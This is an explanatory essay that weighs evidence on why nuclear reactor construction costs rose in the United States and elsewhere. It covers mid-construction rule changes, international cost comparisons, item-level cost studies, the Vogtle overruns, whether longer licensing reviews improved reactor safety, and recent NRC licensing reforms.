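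Demand, prices and rules all changed in the same decade, so their effects on cost can't be separated using one country's cost record. Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants helps a little, because both faced the same economy. Benson found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Inflation alone wouldn't produce that pattern. It suggests that political opposition raised nuclear costs, but it doesn't show which rules were responsible. The coal data also cover only plants finished before 1978.

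### A dispute over the measurements

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected to the study's use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues added in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that, by the original study's figures, interest averaged 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor.

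Leaving out interest understates how much costs rose after the accident. If a project that should take five years takes eleven, and the utility borrows at 8 per cent, a 2.8-fold rise in overnight cost becomes about a 3.6-fold rise with interest included. Including interest therefore makes nuclear power look like a worse investment, but it also raises the estimated cost of any delay caused by regulation.

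Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost. They also defended using overnight cost, which leaves out interest, because financing differs so much between countries and decades that including it would hide any trend in construction costs. Overnight cost is the more useful starting point for tracing the effect of safety rules, but it is not the full price of a plant.

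Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, partly through stricter requirements, but object to treating it as the main cause of the industry's decline. They also think the study's data contradict its conclusion that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive. They would exclude the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, whose high costs make later reactors look cheap. Without the demonstration reactors, costs fell only in South Korea.

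### Rules that changed during construction

Pielke, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, thinks regulators did the most damage by changing requirements for half-built plants. He calls this the best-documented cause of the rise in American reactor costs. He cites the analyst Komanoff, who found that the regulators' guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) also links the industry's poor productivity to design changes that the NRC ordered midway through construction.

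This claim is narrower than the claim that the standards were too strict, and it is easier to believe because a backfit costs much more once a plant is partly built. Pielke wants Congress to prohibit changes during construction unless the NRC finds a substantial hazard. That would prevent some rework, but it would also let some plants open with faults that regulators had found but did not consider substantial hazards.

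He relies too heavily on the 2.8-fold figure. He reasons that because overnight cost excludes interest, the increase must reflect physical rework and redesign. But delays also raise overnight cost, whatever their cause, because crews sit idle and supervisors stay on site for extra years. Separating the cost of delay from the cost of rework and redesign requires engineers' accounts of individual cost items.

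Changing rules also can't explain every expensive reactor. The two new reactors at Vogtle had an overnight cost of about $7,700 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, several times that of American reactors in the early 1970s. Pielke reports that the US Department of Energy blamed components that failed tests 40 to 80 per cent of the time, late deliveries, incomplete engineering when construction began, and an inexperienced workforce. None of these is a rule that changed during construction. A critic of regulation could still answer that the workers were inexperienced because the country had built so few reactors for thirty years, partly due to regulation.

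### France and South Korea

If reactor costs fell in even one country, then rising costs are not inevitable. Explaining the fall is much harder, because countries differ in wages, ownership and finance as well as in their rules.

France had one state-owned utility, one reactor supplier and a centralised regulator. It built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of 1,300 megawatts and four of a later design (Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*). Costs stayed roughly level within each design and jumped with each new one. That supports the case for standard designs, but costs still rose under a centralised system. Liu attributes the jumps to larger and more complicated reactors, built partly to make an American design more French.

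Nordhaus thinks regulation raises costs mainly by making reactors more complex. France's newest design, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. He estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. However, cost records don't show whether a company added a cooling system because a regulator insisted on it or because the company wanted to sell a safer reactor.

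The French figures are also in dispute. According to Koomey and colleagues, the official audit behind them left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs, so the fleet's overnight cost was €83 billion, not €73 billion. An error of that size affects estimates of how steeply French costs rose, but it is small compared with the difference between France and the United States.

South Korea is the main example of falling costs. Its first commercial reactor, an imported Westinghouse design started in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. Reactors started in 1997 cost $1,690 per kilowatt. The country began with large imported reactors instead of small experimental ones, then chose a single design and built it repeatedly. One utility designs, builds and runs them all. Nordhaus notes that South Korea had built nine reactors of three imported designs before it standardised, and that those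 nine cost about as much as many of the standard ones, so repetition may explain less of the fall in costs than people usually think.

Reactors that South Korea started between 2008 and 2013 cost slightly more, at $1,762 to $2,061 per kilowatt, and took longer, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts. The scandal raises the possibility that weak quality checks had kept some earlier costs down.

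All of these Korean figures come from the utility, and no independent auditor has checked them. Gilbert and colleagues found that the 2016 study gave the number of Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28, and suspected that it had included estimates for unfinished plants. The dates support this suspicion, because the utility supplied the data in 2014, when the newest reactor was about a year into construction.

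Japan built reactors about as quickly as South Korea, but its costs still went up, so fast construction doesn't guarantee low costs. Japan's costs ranged from about $1,300 to $2,400 per kilowatt for reactors started through the late 1970s, and from $2,200 to $5,700 for those started from the 1980s on.

### China

China has expanded its nuclear fleet more than any other country over the past two decades, and had 58 operating reactors in 2024. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that China's construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and remained largely stable afterwards. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as in either country.

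The researchers mainly credit domestic supply chains. At first, China imported reactors while its own firms did the civil engineering and made simple parts. From 2005, those firms also made complex, safety-critical components. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. The state also provided cheap loans and kept electricity prices and rules stable.

Experience seems to have helped less than many people expect. Firms with more experience got faster at building the structure but slower at installing the equipment, which became more complicated over time. The second reactor at a site took about as long as the first. *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (Liu 2025) concludes that savings come mostly from the first several units and then stop. Pielke, by contrast, expects that building ten identical American reactors would cut costs steeply.

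The evidence that steady rules kept costs down is weaker than the evidence about supply chains. All the Chinese reactors were built under the same national government, so the data contain no comparison group with unstable rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China did decide that it needed safer reactors, and the first ones of each new design took longer and cost more. Liu warns that the newer designs, many of them still under construction, have pushed costs up. (Pielke lists the newest Chinese design as the cheapest, at about $1,300 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Liu's own figure for it comes to about $1,700 in the same dollars.)

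The Chinese numbers are rough. Liu collected them from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and environmental assessments, because getting independently audited data is "basically impossible everywhere". Most sources gave only the total investment, so he estimated the overnight cost by assuming 3.5 per cent interest. He found that plants with a higher share of domestic content were cheaper, but companies calculate that share from the value of their contracts. An overpriced foreign contract therefore both raises a plant's cost and lowers its domestic share, which would produce some of the relationship by itself.

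He also reports that the newest Chinese design costs about $2 per watt in China and about twice that in Pakistan. Since the design is the same, a cost gap that large between countries doesn't have to come from different safety requirements for the reactor.

### Whether local power slows construction

Benson suspects that local governments' power explains part of the difference between countries. People near a reactor bear most of the danger while the benefits spread across the country, so local politicians have reason to obstruct it. Builders had effectively finished California's Diablo Canyon plant in 1973, but it did not enter commercial operation until 1985, after major work to protect it against earthquakes. Safety licensing was a federal responsibility, but state agencies and local activists had pressed for stricter scrutiny.

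To test the idea, Benson assembled data on commercial reactors worldwide. He studied construction time instead of cost because the dates are more reliable. After allowing for the design features he could measure, he found that a one-standard-deviation increase in political decentralisation was associated with about 9.5 per cent more construction time, or eight months for a typical large reactor. Reactors in federal countries took about 23 per cent longer to build than those in unitary countries.

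The association disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. One possible reason is that too few models were built in countries with very different politics to detect an effect. Another is that decentralised countries required extra safety equipment missing from his data, in which case safety rules may have caused the delay after all. The features he could measure explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in construction time, and they did not predict longer times for later reactors. This counts somewhat against Nordhaus's view that the cost of regulation lies mainly in reactor designs, although Benson had little information on safety systems.

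Construction time also leaves out the time before crews pour the first concrete. Japanese reactors took 4.7 years to build on average, against 7.4 worldwide, but nearly half of the country's attempts to find a site failed, and utilities built only where the community had agreed. India fits the theory worst because it is a federal country, yet the heavy-water reactors it developed itself became substantially quicker to build as it gained experience.

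## How much of the cost rise engineers can trace to safety rules

National cost records show that American reactors became more expensive to build, but not which parts of construction became more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined construction costs item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Both advocates and opponents of deregulation quote the results, often wrongly.

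The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the overnight costs of 107 American plants to calculate a *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. One widely used industry guideline assumes a rate of 6 per cent, so a plant that cost $100 would cost $94 after a doubling. The rate for the American plants was −115 per cent. At that rate, a $100 plant would cost $215 after one doubling and about $460 after two.

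The term "learning rate" is misleading because the formula doesn't measure learning. Capacity and cost both rose over time, so stricter rules could produce a negative rate even if every builder was improving.

An industry average might also hide savings within particular designs, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity. Costs rose in all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them. This is evidence against the idea that repetition alone cuts costs. However, plants of one "design" shared a reactor model but could differ in much else, and later plants also faced newer rules.

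### Which costs rose

A Department of Energy database divides the cost of one Westinghouse plant design into 61 accounts. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated each account's share of the plant's total cost increase between 1976 and 1987. *Indirect costs* made up 72 per cent of the rise. These costs support construction and include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Direct costs are the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

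The reactor model stayed the same, so builders were mostly paying for more design work, checking and supervision around it. The accounts don't show who demanded the extra work. In 1988, the database's compilers blamed the spread of safety rules, owners' and designers' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality requirements and managers' preoccupation with inspections. They also blamed low morale, which they thought all the other problems had caused. Most of these causes are connected to regulation, but the compilers didn't estimate how much each contributed.

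### The containment building

To get closer to causes, the researchers modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost per unit of the plant's electrical capacity is

*C* = Σ (*V*/*Q*)(*fp* + *w*/*v*)

The sum covers the foundation, shell and dome. *V* is the volume of each structure, *Q* the plant's capacity, *f* the share of that volume a material fills, *p* the material's price, *w* the hourly wage and *v* the volume a worker installs in an hour. In words, cost is volume multiplied by the price of materials and labour.

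The next step is to divide a cost increase among these variables. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the labour cost of a wall rises from $100 to $300 because wages go up by half and crews work half as fast. The two changes multiply, so there is no obvious way to split the extra $200. The researchers use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. This assigns ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 of the increase, or about $74, to higher wages and ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about $126, to slower work.

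Between 1976 and 1987, the containment building's design didn't change. The building became more expensive mainly because workers installed steel 40 per cent more slowly and concrete 50 per cent more slowly. About 80 per cent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 came after 1987, with Westinghouse's AP1000 design. In an emergency, air flowing between the AP1000's steel vessel and its concrete shell cools the reactor with less help from operators. But separating the two layers meant each had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick.

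Finally, the researchers linked each change to the human activity behind it. *Research and development* covers redesign. *Safety-related process interference* covers delays on site from inspectors and quality checks. *Worsening despite doing* covers slower work that no rule directly required, for instance because morale fell or tools were missing. Changes from outside the industry, such as commodity prices, are a separate category. Safety-related interference accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the rise in the building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017.

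### What the 30 per cent means

Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports this finding as "at least 30%" of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988, which is the usual misreading. The figure describes one building over a longer period, and that building's direct cost was 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. If the building accounted for 4 per cent of the total in 1976 and its cost then doubled, 30 per cent of the increase would equal about 1.2 per cent of the whole plant's 1976 cost.

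The share for a whole plant could be lower than the 30 per cent for the containment. The containment is the largest structure built to nuclear safety standards, so inspections may slow it more than they slow a cooling tower.

The share due to safety rules could also be higher, because the other categories include some effects of regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required more documentation of construction work, and companies set up quality-assurance programmes in response. Eash-Gates and colleagues count part of the resulting slowdown as research and development. Safety rules also cause some redesigns. According to the Institute for Progress, the NRC made Westinghouse change the AP1000's containment building in 2009 to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after the company had applied for approval. In MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant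 cost overruns in the U.S.*, Jessika Trancik, who led the research, gives both site conditions and changing safety rules as reasons for redesign. And if the database's compilers were right about morale, regulation also indirectly caused some of the "worsening despite doing".

The division also depends on judgement. The researchers used their knowledge of construction and a review of patents and journal papers to assign the slowdown of 1976–1987 to three mechanisms at once, and other engineers could reasonably divide it differently.

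The starting date also matters, since regulators had already added many requirements by 1976. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 estimate that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised plant costs by 176 per cent. It also cites an estimate that the changes required after Three Mile Island added 10 per cent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 per cent to its materials. If both estimates are right, the earlier rules cost far more than the later ones, at least for plants that didn't have to be altered during construction.

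### The price of nuclear-grade materials

Critics of regulation often quote two other percentages, from *A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre. The report estimated that the premium for nuclear quality makes up 23 per cent of a reactor's concrete cost and 41 per cent of its structural steel cost.

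Dawson and Sabharwall priced a typical 1,000-megawatt plant twice, once with nuclear-grade materials in its safety-related parts and once with ordinary materials everywhere. They used a 2007 industry guideline that put nuclear-grade concrete at $421 a cubic metre and ordinary concrete at $281. Nuclear-grade structural steel cost about $4,450 a tonne and took 58 hours a tonne to install, compared with $2,010 and 13 hours for ordinary steel. Using nuclear-grade materials added about $15 per kilowatt for concrete and $59 for steel.

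That totals $74 million for the plant, or about 1 per cent of the overnight cost per kilowatt at Vogtle. The percentages sound large because they are shares of two fairly small items. But they leave out pumps, valves and cables, and much of the engineering and supervision where costs rose most.

A writer in C3 News Magazine attributes the whole premium to quality control and documentation. Dawson and Sabharwall describe it similarly, but their calculation can't separate paperwork from physical differences. Wald, writing for the Breakthrough Institute, explains that nuclear-grade concrete needs a more precise mixture and a much denser network of steel bars. Cadwallader (2011), in *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components*, says nuclear-grade steel can cost up to ten times as much as ordinary steel, partly because it contains other metals and partly because it must be documented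 from the foundry to the finished part. The complaint about paperwork is fair for some items, though. According to the Institute for Progress, the bars in nuclear concrete are the same material as those in ordinary concrete, and the extra cost often comes from testing and documentation.

The C3 article supports a bill that would let builders use commercial-grade steel and concrete in structures unrelated to safety. The Idaho figures don't show what the bill would save, because they measure the premium in safety-related parts, and the bill wouldn't change the standards for those. Dawson and Sabharwall want a cost-benefit analysis of the premium, and think the premium should come down if nobody can justify it.

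Quality rules can also cost money by interrupting work. At Diablo Canyon, if a pipe got in the way of another component, the crew had to record the conflict and send it to an engineer instead of just moving the pipe. The engineer assessed the conflict and had a new drawing approved. Thousands of times, crews moved to another job while they waited and came back days or weeks later.

### Why workers stood idle

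Over the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, installation slowed by about 14 per cent across the American construction industry. In nuclear construction it slowed five to six times as quickly, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the rules that followed Three Mile Island were a cause. But a 1980 survey of workers at nuclear sites found that they lost about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly for reasons that sound like bad management.

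| Reason for lost time | Hours per worker per week |
|---|---|
| Materials not available | 6.8 |
| Redoing work | 5.75 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 |
| Tools not available | 4.3 |
| Coordinating with other crews | 3.5 |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 |
| Getting instructions | 2.3 |

Inspections account for only about 9 per cent of the lost time. Even if regulators also caused all the rework, the total would be 28 per cent.

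David Petti of Idaho National Laboratory, who worked on a 2018 MIT study of nuclear power, goes furthest in blaming management. McMahon reports in *4 Ways To Lower Nuclear Plant Construction Costs, According To MIT* that Petti attributes the high cost of Western reactors to poor construction management, not to labour costs or regulation. Nordhaus, in his Breakthrough Institute essay, accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that regulation matters because they don't want to reform it.

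The survey can't show how much of the waiting safety rules caused, because it records what workers were waiting for but not why it was late. A crew might have had no pipe because a manager forgot to order it, or because a new rule had changed which pipe they needed. Komanoff, quoted by the Institute for Progress, describes how rule changes disrupted delivery schedules and the order of work. Tool shortages are harder to attribute to the rules, which didn't make them necessary.

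### What went wrong at Vogtle

The two newest reactors at Vogtle were built under more modern rules but still finished late and over budget. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) puts the original estimate at $14 billion and the final cost at nearly $35 billion. The owners expected both reactors to be running by 2017, but the first entered service in July 2023 and the second in April 2024.

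The project had to find new suppliers, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The reactors' combined licence assumed a complete design, but the companies chose to start construction without one. As the design changed, the owners had to ask the NRC for more than 180 licence amendments. The licensing system made the companies' decision more expensive to correct.

Documentation caused a similar problem. *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024), from the federal reactor programme NRIC, warns that if crews don't record their work promptly, they may have to repeat or recheck it. Sometimes later construction has blocked access, so they can't do either. The problem comes partly from the quality rules, which require the records, and partly from poor management, which delays them.

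Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, an abandoned project in South Carolina, worked three to four times more slowly than the industry guideline rate when installing steel and eight to thirteen times more slowly when placing concrete. Vogtle's own reports from 2020 and 2021 show a much smaller gap, with about 1.3 to 1.4 hours spent for each hour of planned work, but they use the project's plan as the baseline rather than the industry guidelines.

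Outside monitors mostly blamed how companies ran the site. ENR, a construction trade publication, reported that after Westinghouse and the contractor Fluor took over the work, the workforce grew but productivity fell. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Georgia Power, the main owner, had not controlled most of the workers. Later, monitors told the Georgia Public Service Commission that the schedule adopted in April 2019 was based on a pace crews had never achieved. In 2020 another monitor predicted that poor productivity and delays would push the project over its latest budget, S&P Global reported.

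The NRC also reviewed its own role. Nist and Lopez-Santiago's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* gave the agency's leaders recommendations based on both American projects. In slides on the report, NRC staff concluded that regulatory activities had not "unnecessarily" delayed construction. This is the agency's judgement of itself, and it does not rule out delays that the staff considered necessary.

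China offers a useful comparison because it built the same design under a different regulator. Its first AP1000, Sanmen 1, took more than nine years from the first nuclear concrete to completion, only about a year less than Vogtle's first. So the NRC can't be the only reason for a slow first build. But Chinese regulators also required design revisions, and safety standards tightened after Fukushima, so regulation may have slowed both projects. On China's second series, builders have reached construction milestones in about half the time, according to Spangler and colleagues. (Many of those reactors are unfinished, so the comparison covers only the milestones reached so far.)

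### Who causes overruns and who gets paid

If an engineer makes a mistake in a drawing, the factory may have to stop and the construction crew may have to wait. The owner pays all of them for the extra time and the lenders more interest. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models separately who causes an overrun and who is paid for it.

The researchers compared two model plants from the Department of Energy's database, both representing reactors that entered service in 1987. The plant representing better-run projects cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the one representing the median project cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. With interest at 4 per cent, the gap is $1.31 billion, which the researchers used their model to divide as follows.

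| Party | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management firms | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 30.7% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| Lenders and investors | 0% | 18.2% |

The regulator's 22 per cent is mostly an assumption. The researchers chose scores for the competence of the engineers and contractors, and calculated how much rework each would cause. They attributed the remaining rework to unfinished designs and blamed the regulator for all of it, because the NRC often ordered changes during construction in that era. They acknowledge that design firms would share the blame. The contractors' score was 1.5 out of 2. Using the same equations, lowering it to 1 cuts the regulator's share to about 10 per cent, and raising it to 2 increases the share to about a third.

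These disputes often end up in court because of how contractors are paid, as the payment column shows. A contractor on a fixed price loses money when someone else causes a delay, while one paid costs plus a percentage earns more. By 2012, the owners and contractors at Vogtle were fighting over $800 million linked to late regulatory approvals, before workers had poured any nuclear-grade concrete.

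The model plants also support the management explanation. The median plant cost 74 per cent more than the better-run plant, even though both entered service in the same year and country. The US Energy Information Administration similarly found that overnight costs were 35 per cent lower when a utility managed construction itself, although those utilities may have been more capable to begin with. Differences in management can therefore explain much of the gap between projects. They explain less about why costs rose over time, because the better-run plant also had to meet the rules of the 1980s, and its $1.46 billion includes the cost of doing so.

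## Whether longer licensing made reactors safer

The money builders spent on meeting the safety rules of the 1980s was wasted only if the rules added little safety. What happened at the plants after they opened gives some indication of how much they added. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) compared how long regulators took to license each American reactor with how often something later went wrong there.

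### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

Reviews became much longer around 1970. Construction-permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for later ones. These reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't fully explain the increase. Operating-licence reviews lengthened even more, from about 21 months before the ruling to about 82 months for applications filed after it.

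Benson measured safety by counting the reports that operators must send the NRC about events such as unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures and radioactive releases above the limit. The data cover 115 reactors from 1984, when the NRC standardised the reporting criteria, to 2020. A reactor whose operating-licence review took 1 per cent longer filed about 0.4 per cent fewer reports a month. At that rate, the increase from 21 to 82 months corresponds to 42 per cent fewer reports.

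Reactors opened at different times, and incidents fell across the industry over the years, so a simple comparison could mislead. Benson compared reactors within the same year and controlled for each one's age, size and ownership, the experience of the firms that designed and built it, the politics of its state, and incidents at similar reactors. Other sets of controls gave estimates between 0.27 and 0.51 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one set.

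Benson warns that this is still not a causal estimate, because review length wasn't assigned at random. Regulators may have spent longer on badly built plants, which would have had more incidents regardless, and this would hide some of the benefit of a long review. The estimate could also show a benefit that doesn't exist, because regulators timed the end of the operating-licence review to match the end of construction. The measured review time therefore includes months when the owner was short of money or had stopped work. At Watts Bar, in Tennessee, construction stopped after the owner had applied for its licences, so the reviews look extremely long. The estimate barely changes when Benson also controls for construction cost and total building time, which makes it less likely that construction delays explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

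Some other results support the critics of regulation. Reactors with longer construction-permit reviews did not have fewer incidents. Reactors whose state governments were more active in licensing tended to have longer operating-licence reviews, but they did not have fewer incidents either. From the 1970s, liberal states intervened most. Benson doubts that their interventions made the plants safer, because a main concern was that people couldn't evacuate the surrounding area, which has little to do with how the reactor works. There was also no sign that newer reactors, which faced stricter rules before they opened, had fewer incidents than older ones.

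However, this method can't detect the benefit of a rule that makes every reactor safer. After hearings that began in 1972, the AEC set new requirements for emergency core cooling, the system that keeps the fuel from melting if normal cooling fails, and applied them to reactors that already had licences. Old and new plants both became safer, so comparing them would not reveal the benefit. Benson thinks the largest design improvements were of this kind. Operating licences, by contrast, set limits and procedures for a particular plant, which may be why only the operating-licence review shows a benefit.

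Event reports are also a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown, because few of them describe anything serious. A meltdown usually requires several failures at once, and an operator could eliminate most everyday faults without making the dangerous combinations any rarer. The number of reports depends partly on how readily operators file them. Benson suggests studying more serious events, such as those the NRC classes as significant precursors to an accident, but they are so rare that differences between reactors would be hard to detect.

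The benefit has also shrunk over time. A typical reactor filed about five reports a month in the mid-1980s and has filed about one every three months since 2001. A 42 per cent reduction would have prevented about two reports a month in the 1980s, but today it would prevent about one every seven months. The typical reactor filed 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, so most of the improvement came long after licensing. This fits Wildavsky's view that people make a technology safe by operating it, though regulators supervised the plants throughout.

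### What objectors achieved

State governments and members of the public could formally object at construction-permit hearings, and the industry's supporters accused them of stalling. Cohen tested that claim in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) by sorting the objections into six types and estimating how much longer the review took when someone raised each type. The estimates control for the application year because workloads and rules changed so much over time.

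| Subject of objection | Raised | Rejected or set aside | Change in review time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review procedure | 25 | 21 | +6.4 |
| Environmental effects | 22 | 14 | −2.2 |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | +0.5 |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | +11.2 |
| Quality checks, evacuation, security | 14 | 14 | +7.1 |
| Conduct of the hearing | 40 | 21 | −3.7 |

Objectors usually lost. Of the 103 objections about safety or the environment, the licensing boards rejected or set aside 87, and they granted only four that Cohen counted as major. All 18 objections about accidents failed for the same reason, which was that the boards thought they concerned reactors in general and not the plant at hand. Yet those objections went with the longest delays, about 11 months. (The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 18 months.)

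Cohen found that opponents' complaints about the conduct of the hearing were not associated with long delays. If opponents had merely been stalling, one would expect them to be, because nearly all the well-funded opponents made such complaints. The boards could have dismissed questions about accidents immediately, but they allowed long discussions of them. Cohen concludes that most of the delay came from the NRC's own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe.

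But regulators can be uncertain for 11 months without making a reactor safer. If the discussion changed nothing at the plant, longer construction-permit reviews would not lead to fewer incidents, and Benson later found that they didn't. Cohen argues that objections worked indirectly. Staff may have prepared more carefully when they expected opposition, and the repeated arguments about core cooling helped shape rules for every reactor. The NRC had also required design changes in every application it reviewed by 1978, although that doesn't show how many of the changes mattered.

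Some of the delay had nothing to do with safety. No private group contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's application for its Hartsville plant, but the permit still took 32 months. The Comptroller General, who audits federal agencies, judged about seven of those months unnecessary. NRC staff took 57 days to check that the application was complete, although the agency's rules generally allowed 30, and another 33 days to publish a short routine notice. At Forked River, in New Jersey, regulators took 26 months just to assemble a licensing board.

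Better administration could have removed delays like these without making reactors less safe. The reform proposals of the 1970s went further, and some would have limited public participation or dropped operating-licence reviews. Cohen thought such streamlining might threaten safety. Benson's results suggest that dropping the operating-licence review would have been a bigger mistake than limiting public participation, since the review is the only part of licensing associated with fewer incidents.

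### Whether the gain was worth the cost

Even if longer reviews made reactors safer, they may have cost more than they were worth. Cohen cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each month's delay to a construction permit cost $3.6 million, about a third of 1 per cent of the cost of building the plant. Cohen's own estimate was twice as high. By these estimates, the 11 months of delay associated with an objection about accidents added roughly 4 to 8 per cent to the cost of a plant. That is a large sum, but small compared with the rise in construction costs over the same period.

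Analysts usually judge a safety measure by its cost per life saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer review costs $200 million and halves a plant's yearly chance of a severe accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the accident would kill 1,000 people, the review saves an expected two lives over 40 years, at $100 million each. If it would kill 10,000, the review saves an expected 20 lives, at $10 million each.

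The NRC makes a similar calculation but puts a dollar value on radiation dose. In 2022 guidance, it valued each *person-rem* of avoided dose at $5,200. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people. The NRC got the $5,200 figure by multiplying $9 million per life by an estimated 5.8-in-10,000 chance of death per person-rem. At $9 million per life, the hypothetical review narrowly fails the test if the accident would kill 10,000 people and fails badly if it would kill 1,000.

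The accident would also cause damage through evacuation, clean-up and lost electricity. If that damage came to $200 billion, halving the accident's probability would prevent an expected $400 million of damage over 40 years, and the review would be worth its cost even if the accident killed nobody.

A full account would also include the harm from whatever people use while they wait for a new plant. If an older power plant kills 50 people a year and has to run for one more year, those deaths alone outnumber the 20 lives saved. But waiting only causes this harm if people need the new plant's electricity. At Nine Mile Point 2, in New York, opponents argued that the region might not need the power, and the licensing board sided with the owner. Shortly afterwards, the owner postponed the plant by a year because demand had fallen. An operating-licence review also delays nothing if it finishes before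 construction does, so most of the 82 months may have caused little delay.

The NRC comes closest to weighing safety against cost in this way when it applies its backfit test to new requirements for existing plants. The cost of meeting such requirements can vary greatly. According to Cohen, the NRC had ordered only two major changes to existing plants by 1978. One was new fire protection, ordered after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which cost about $1 million a plant. The other was emergency core cooling, which was so expensive that Consolidated Edison shut down Indian Point 1, near New York City, instead of complying.

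The backfit test doesn't apply to the time staff spend reviewing a new plant, so it gives them no reason to ask whether another six months of questions would be worth the delay.

### Reactors that had to make money

Companies also have their own reasons to avoid accidents. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities with government-set prices sold about half of American reactors to independent power companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity. Some policymakers had worried that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

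The likely reason is that owners in a competitive market lose a great deal of money when an incident shuts a reactor. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so each day of operation brings in a large profit. Under the old system, a utility could usually recover its costs from customers, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. A reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Benson found about 17 per cent fewer event reports at the reactors that were sold, but doesn't claim that the sales caused the difference. Still, none of these studies found that competition made reactors less safe.

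This finding is weak support for relaxing safety rules, because the states deregulated prices but the NRC kept its powers. In an article about the research, Hausman (2014) says the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict. Owners fear incidents partly because the NRC can close a plant it considers unsafe. The law limits what owners would pay after a catastrophe, so profit alone gives them too little reason to prevent one. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less to gain from repairing it. Hausman's data, like Benson's, cover minor incidents and can't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

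### The American reforms as a test

The United States is now trying out faster licensing. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. In Cohen's records, the construction permit alone took an average of 13 months for applications filed in 1966 and almost 38 months for those filed in 1970. Recent reviews were already getting faster when the order came out. Six days after it, the NRC approved a reactor design from the company NuScale, about 22 months after accepting the application. (That was approval of a design, not permission to build it anywhere.)

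By late 2026 the NRC had finished some of the new rules. In March it completed Part 53, an optional licensing route for new designs that grew out of an earlier law. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July that may be the agency's most important licensing change in a generation. In October, the NRC finished a rule that lets companies support their applications with data from reactors built under Energy Department or military demonstration programmes. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this was the first major change to the reactor rules completed under the order.

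Another October rule sets schedules for contested hearings, which often used to take years. Most should now finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin as soon as a board accepts an objection, rather than after staff finish reviewing the application. The rule applies only to hearing opportunities that open after it takes effect, so nobody yet knows whether the NRC will meet the schedules.

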